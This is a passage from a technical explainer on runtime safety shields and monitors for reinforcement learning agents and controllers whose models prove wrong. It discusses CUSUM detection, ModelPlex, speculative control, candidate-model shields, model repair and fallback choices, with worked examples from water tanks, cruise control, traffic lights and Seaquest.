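To test the upper bound of 0.2, the designer can count slides. If the true chance is 0.2, 9 or more slides in 20 tries happen only 1 per cent of the time, and if it is lower, they are rarer still. The designer can therefore raise an alarm at 9 slides. With 100 tries, the corresponding threshold is 31 slides:

| True chance of sliding | Alarm after 20 tries | Alarm after 100 tries |
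|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 75% | over 99.9% |

A small error takes many more tries to detect than a large one. Repeating the test also produces false alarms. If the true value is 0.2, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 separate batches of 20 tries is 63 per cent. A designer who tests many transitions or tests often must set higher thresholds.

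If the environment may change during the run, a running score works better than a long-term average. For example, the score could rise by 2 after every slide and fall by 1 after every try without one, but never drop below zero, so that years of normal behaviour cannot delay the detection of a new fault. If the alarm is set at a score of 12, it goes off after about 22 tries on average when the true chance of a slide is 0.5. When the chance is 0.2, false alarms come about 1,650 tries apart.

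This is a version of CUSUM, a standard method for detecting changes. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues suggest it in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) for models with too many states to test each transition separately. For a traffic junction, they propose watching the average number of cars waiting in each lane.

Statistical detection can cause accidents when the events it counts are dangerous. If the robot's true chance of sliding onto the ice is 0.5, it slides about 11 times in 22 tries. If the ice then leads to the pit with probability 0.2, the test causes about two accidents.

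### Deriving the check from a safety proof

Writing the checks by hand can introduce mistakes. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead derives them from a model that a theorem prover has already shown to be safe. Its example is also a water tank. The controller chooses a net flow f and acts again within ε seconds, and the level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m.

The method has three steps:

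1. A proof establishes that every run of the model is safe.
2. For a single control cycle, the prover writes down the statement that the model has at least one run from the previous readings to the new ones.
3. The prover simplifies this statement to plain arithmetic and proves that the arithmetic implies it.

If the arithmetic holds in every cycle, the observed run is also a run of the model, so the safety proof covers it. For the tank, the result amounts to two checks:

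−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

x_new = x + f·t, with x_new ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

The first check applies to the controller and the second to the physics. Suppose m is 100 litres, the level is 95 litres, and a cycle lasts up to 10 seconds. The highest permitted flow is then 0.5 litres per second, so the first check rejects a command of 0.8, which could bring the level to 103. If the controller chooses 0.5, the level should be 97 after four seconds, so a reading of 97.6 fails the second check.

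Even the smallest measurement error would make the equality in the second check fail, so a practical model has to include the error. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors do not reveal the whole state. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs from the older Simplex design by checking the physics as well as the controller. In both, a trusted controller takes over when a check fails.

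By the time a deviation is detected, it may be too late to respond. Mitsch and Platzer show that the fallback is provably safe only if the designer can bound how far the real system departs from the model. Suppose the real flow into a tank can exceed the commanded flow by at most 0.2 litres per second. Over a 10-second cycle, the level can end up 2 litres too high, so the controller should plan for a maximum of 98 litres instead of 100. The fallback, draining at 1 litre per second, then still lowers the level by at least 0.8 litres per second. Without such a bound, Mitsch and Platzer promise only that the attempt to limit the damage will start as early as possible.

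### Loosening control when the model fails

ModelPlex switches to a fail-safe action when a check fails. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) instead let the learning agent take over, a method they call justified speculative control. At each step, the program checks whether the last observed step fits the model. The agent must choose a verified action if it does, but may choose any action if it does not. In a second version, the agent's reward during a mismatch depends on how close it is to modelled behaviour, so it learns to return there.

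The water tank surge from the previous section shows why this might help. Once the level jumps to almost 96 litres, only closing the valve early is sure to prevent an overflow, but a shield that still enforces the three-second rule forbids closing it early.

There are several reasons to be wary of lifting every restriction, however:

- A failed check invalidates the proof but not everything the designer knows. An open valve still fills the tank, and brakes usually still slow a car.
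- The agent has trained mostly where the model holds, so it has the least experience in the situations where it is now free to act.
- A faulty reading or an overcautious check can switch off a shield that was correct.
- If unmodelled situations offer high rewards, the agent may learn to bring them about. The second version reduces this incentive by changing the reward.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated cruise control, in which a car follows another and can accelerate, brake or hold its relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states. In half of the tests, the environment moved the cars 2 units closer together with a probability of 5 per cent, which the model ruled out:

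| Environment and method | Crashes | Falls too far behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model correct, speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Model correct, ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Disturbed, speculative control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Disturbed, ordinary learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The method almost eliminated crashes, but the car fell behind the one in front in runs from 96 per cent of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that the car falls behind less often with their method than with ordinary learning, but their figures contradict this.

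Rewarding the agent for returning to modelled behaviour made little difference. When the probability of the disturbance was 50 per cent, crashes fell from 41 to 34, a difference that could be due to chance. When it was 5 per cent, they fell from 3 to 2.

These experiments do not show whether loosening control is wise, because they include no agent whose shield stayed on and none that braked when a check failed. A more cautious design would specify in advance which rules the agent may break. In the tank example, the agent could break the three-second rule, which only protects the valve from wear, but it would still have to keep the valve closed when the level is high.

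### Keeping several candidate models

Fulton and Platzer later acknowledged that earlier methods, including their own, give no formal guarantee once the model's assumptions fail. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) therefore starts with several models, each with its own safety proof and checks. After each step, the program discards the models that the observation contradicts. The agent may take only actions that are safe in every remaining model.

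For example, suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and the driver's strongest braking command is 5 m/s². The designer doesn't know how well the brakes respond, so she writes three models, in which the brakes achieve 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the command. The car would need 67, 50 or 40 metres to stop, respectively, so the shield reserves 67 metres. If the car brakes at full command for one second and slows to 16 m/s, only the 80 per cent model fits. At that speed, the shield needs to reserve 32 metres, compared with 43 under the most pessimistic model.

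The safety theorem requires that the true model be among the candidates and that some action be safe in all of them at every step. If the brakes actually achieve 70 per cent, the car slows to 16.5 m/s, which is inconsistent with all three models. No models remain, so the published algorithm allows every action, because any action is trivially safe in an empty set of models. This is the same gap as the literal shield's "paradise state". A program should treat an empty list of models as an alarm and switch to a fallback.

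An agent can also choose actions that narrow the list of possible models. One version of the algorithm sometimes requires a safe action that would distinguish between the remaining models. Fulton and Platzer prove that this version eventually leaves only the true model if, for each wrong model, every state has a safe action that rules it out. A car that never brakes may not meet this condition, because it learns nothing about its brakes.

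The designer can generate some candidate models automatically. Fulton and Platzer provide five kinds of update that change a model and its proof together. One adds a disturbance to the equations, another turns a stationary obstacle into a moving one, and a third learns linear equations of motion from data without needing an earlier model.

The main experiment used cruise control again, with an unknown factor that multiplied the car's relative acceleration. The factor changed between episodes but stayed constant within each one. Over 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, the new method had no crashes and earned more reward than justified speculative control, which had 204 crashes. The new method had an advantage that it may not have in practice, because the candidates covered the kind of error that the researchers introduced.

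In another test, a car crossed an intersection and then had to avoid a pedestrian who might step into the road. The program restored the full list of models between the two tasks. Otherwise, it could have discarded a model because of evidence from the intersection, even though the car needed that model for the pedestrian task.

### Rebuilding the abstraction from observations

A designer who cannot list the candidate models can let the program revise a single model continuously. Pranger and colleagues do this for traffic lights. Their shield overrides the usual controller when the queues become too unequal. It minimizes the long-run average of two penalties, one for unequal queues and a fixed one for each override, so it improves performance but does not enforce a hard safety rule.

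The model records the number of cars waiting on each of four roads and the controller's next command. It stays finite by treating all queue lengths at or above a cut-off as the same. In the experiments, the cut-off started at 3 cars per road. After the first 1,000 seconds, the program updated the model every 500 seconds by raising the cut-offs to the longest queues observed so far and inserting the latest probability estimates. It then computed a new shield.

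The program gives less weight to old observations when it estimates the probability of each outcome. After each step, it multiplies every count for the current state and action by a factor λ below 1, then adds 1 to the count of the observed outcome. In one example, an action has 162 possible outcomes, each with a starting count of 1, and λ is 0.9. Observing an outcome once raises its estimated probability from 0.006 to 1.9 / (161 × 0.9 + 1.9) = 0.013.

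Discounting speeds up the estimate for the worn part from the previous section. An ordinary average took 10,000 tries and about 500 crashes to reach 3 per cent, while discounting with λ = 0.999 takes about 700 tries and 35 crashes.

But a low λ makes the estimates unstable. Pranger and colleagues used λ = 0.3 in their experiments, which eventually gives the latest observation about 70 per cent of the weight. This is acceptable in a traffic shield, and other values of λ changed waiting times only slightly. In a model of rare accidents, however, the estimated risk would jump to 70 per cent after one accident and fall to 21 per cent after the next safe try.

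After 500 seconds of the first experiment, 65 per cent of the cars began to arrive on one road. The fixed controller let long queues build up, while the shields reduced total waiting time by orders of magnitude. With the lowest override penalty, the cut-offs grew from 3 on every road to 8, 7, 11 and 4. With the highest penalty, the shield intervened later, and the cut-offs grew to 10, 9, 14 and 4. The shields also reduced waiting times in a simulation of Helsinki, where a blocked highway sent traffic through six shielded junctions.

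The program can rebuild the shield this often because each calculation is fast. With a cut-off of 9, the calculation took 0.16 seconds, compared with 632 seconds for an older method that treated the controller as an opponent. With a cut-off of 30, it took 15 seconds. The speed comes from assuming that the controller behaves randomly according to estimated probabilities, which is a weaker basis for a safety guarantee.

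Rebuilding can correct probabilities and separate states that the model merged, but it cannot add a transition the designer left out, because Pranger and colleagues assume that the possible transitions are known.

### Rewriting a false assumption

The repairing shield of Georgescu and colleagues can change which transitions the model allows. It was the shield that kept following the corrected rule in the mine after high water and methane occurred together. The designer writes both the assumptions about the environment and the rules for the agent as logical formulas. When an observation breaks an assumption, the program pauses the agent and repairs the formulas:

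1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed run.
2. A second program checks whether a shield can still enforce all the rules.
3. If not, it produces a strategy by which the environment could force a violation, and the learning program uses this strategy to weaken the rules.
4. The second program computes a new shield.

In the mine, the repair first deletes the assumption that high water and methane never coincide. The two pump rules then conflict, so the repair limits the high-water rule to times without methane. Weakening the methane rule instead would also resolve the conflict but could cause an explosion, so somebody has to tell the program which rule matters more.

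Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new assumptions allow the observed run and everything the old assumptions allowed, and that the agent has a permitted action after the repair. They do not prove that the repair leaves the original rules unchanged. For example, the submarine with 13 units of oxygen is 14 steps from the surface, so it cannot obey the oxygen rule whatever the shield does, and a repair could succeed only by weakening that rule.

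In the *Seaquest* experiment, the warning came early enough for the submarine to surface. When the recorded repair began, the submarine was at a depth of 35 with 48 units of oxygen. It rises 4 units of depth per step, so it needed 9 steps to surface and had enough oxygen for 24 steps. The repair kept the oxygen rule and dropped the requirement to keep rescuing divers at the two deepest levels.

The agent with the repairing shield never ran out of oxygen in the test. It scored 58.8, compared with 75.6 for an agent whose shield had the corrected model from the start and about 20 for the two cautious methods without a shield. The difference between the two shielded agents may be due to chance, since each method had five training runs and the standard errors for these agents were 20 and 14.

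The full specification already included a faster rate of oxygen use, two units per step, and an assumption that this rate would never begin. The repair only deleted that assumption for one oxygen level, so it did not have to infer an unknown physical process. A leak that none of the model's variables could describe would be much harder to repair.

Some assumptions can never be observed to fail. In an extended version of the mine, whenever the water is high, the pump must eventually clear it. This is impossible if methane never goes away, so the designer assumes that methane-free periods of at least two steps keep recurring. No finite run can disprove this, because another such period could still come later. The program can only warn people when none has occurred for a long time.

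### Choosing a fallback

While the program repairs the model, something has to control the agent. Every option relies on prior knowledge that must remain true after the original model has failed:

| Fallback | What the designer must know | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent can still stop, and standing still is safe | The agent is a drone in flight, or a car on a railway crossing |
| Switch to a known safe controller | How far the real system can depart from the model | The deviation exceeds this bound |
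| Widen the ranges | Which transitions are possible, and ranges that include the new behaviour | The current state is already losing in the wider model |
| Ask a human | How long the person needs, and how to keep the agent safe until then | The danger comes sooner than the response |

Stopping requires the least knowledge, so it is a sensible default for a slow robot on level ground. It is only a partial solution for the mine, because switching off the pump prevents an explosion but lets the water rise.

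A known safe controller can handle systems that must keep moving, but its designer has to leave a margin in advance. In the example with the 10-second cycle, this means giving up the top 2 litres of the tank at all times, even if the model never fails.

Widening the ranges leaves the agent more freedom, but it may come too late. After the surge, even a shield recomputed for an inflow of 3 litres per second has no safe action, because the tank is at 96 litres and two more seconds with the valve open could raise the level to 102. The agent has to break the three-second rule before it can return to the shield.

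A human can recognize causes that the model has no variables for, but needs time to understand the situation. If a driver takes five seconds to respond, a car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres in that time, twice the distance it needs to stop when braking at 4 m/s². The car should therefore start braking before it asks the driver for help.
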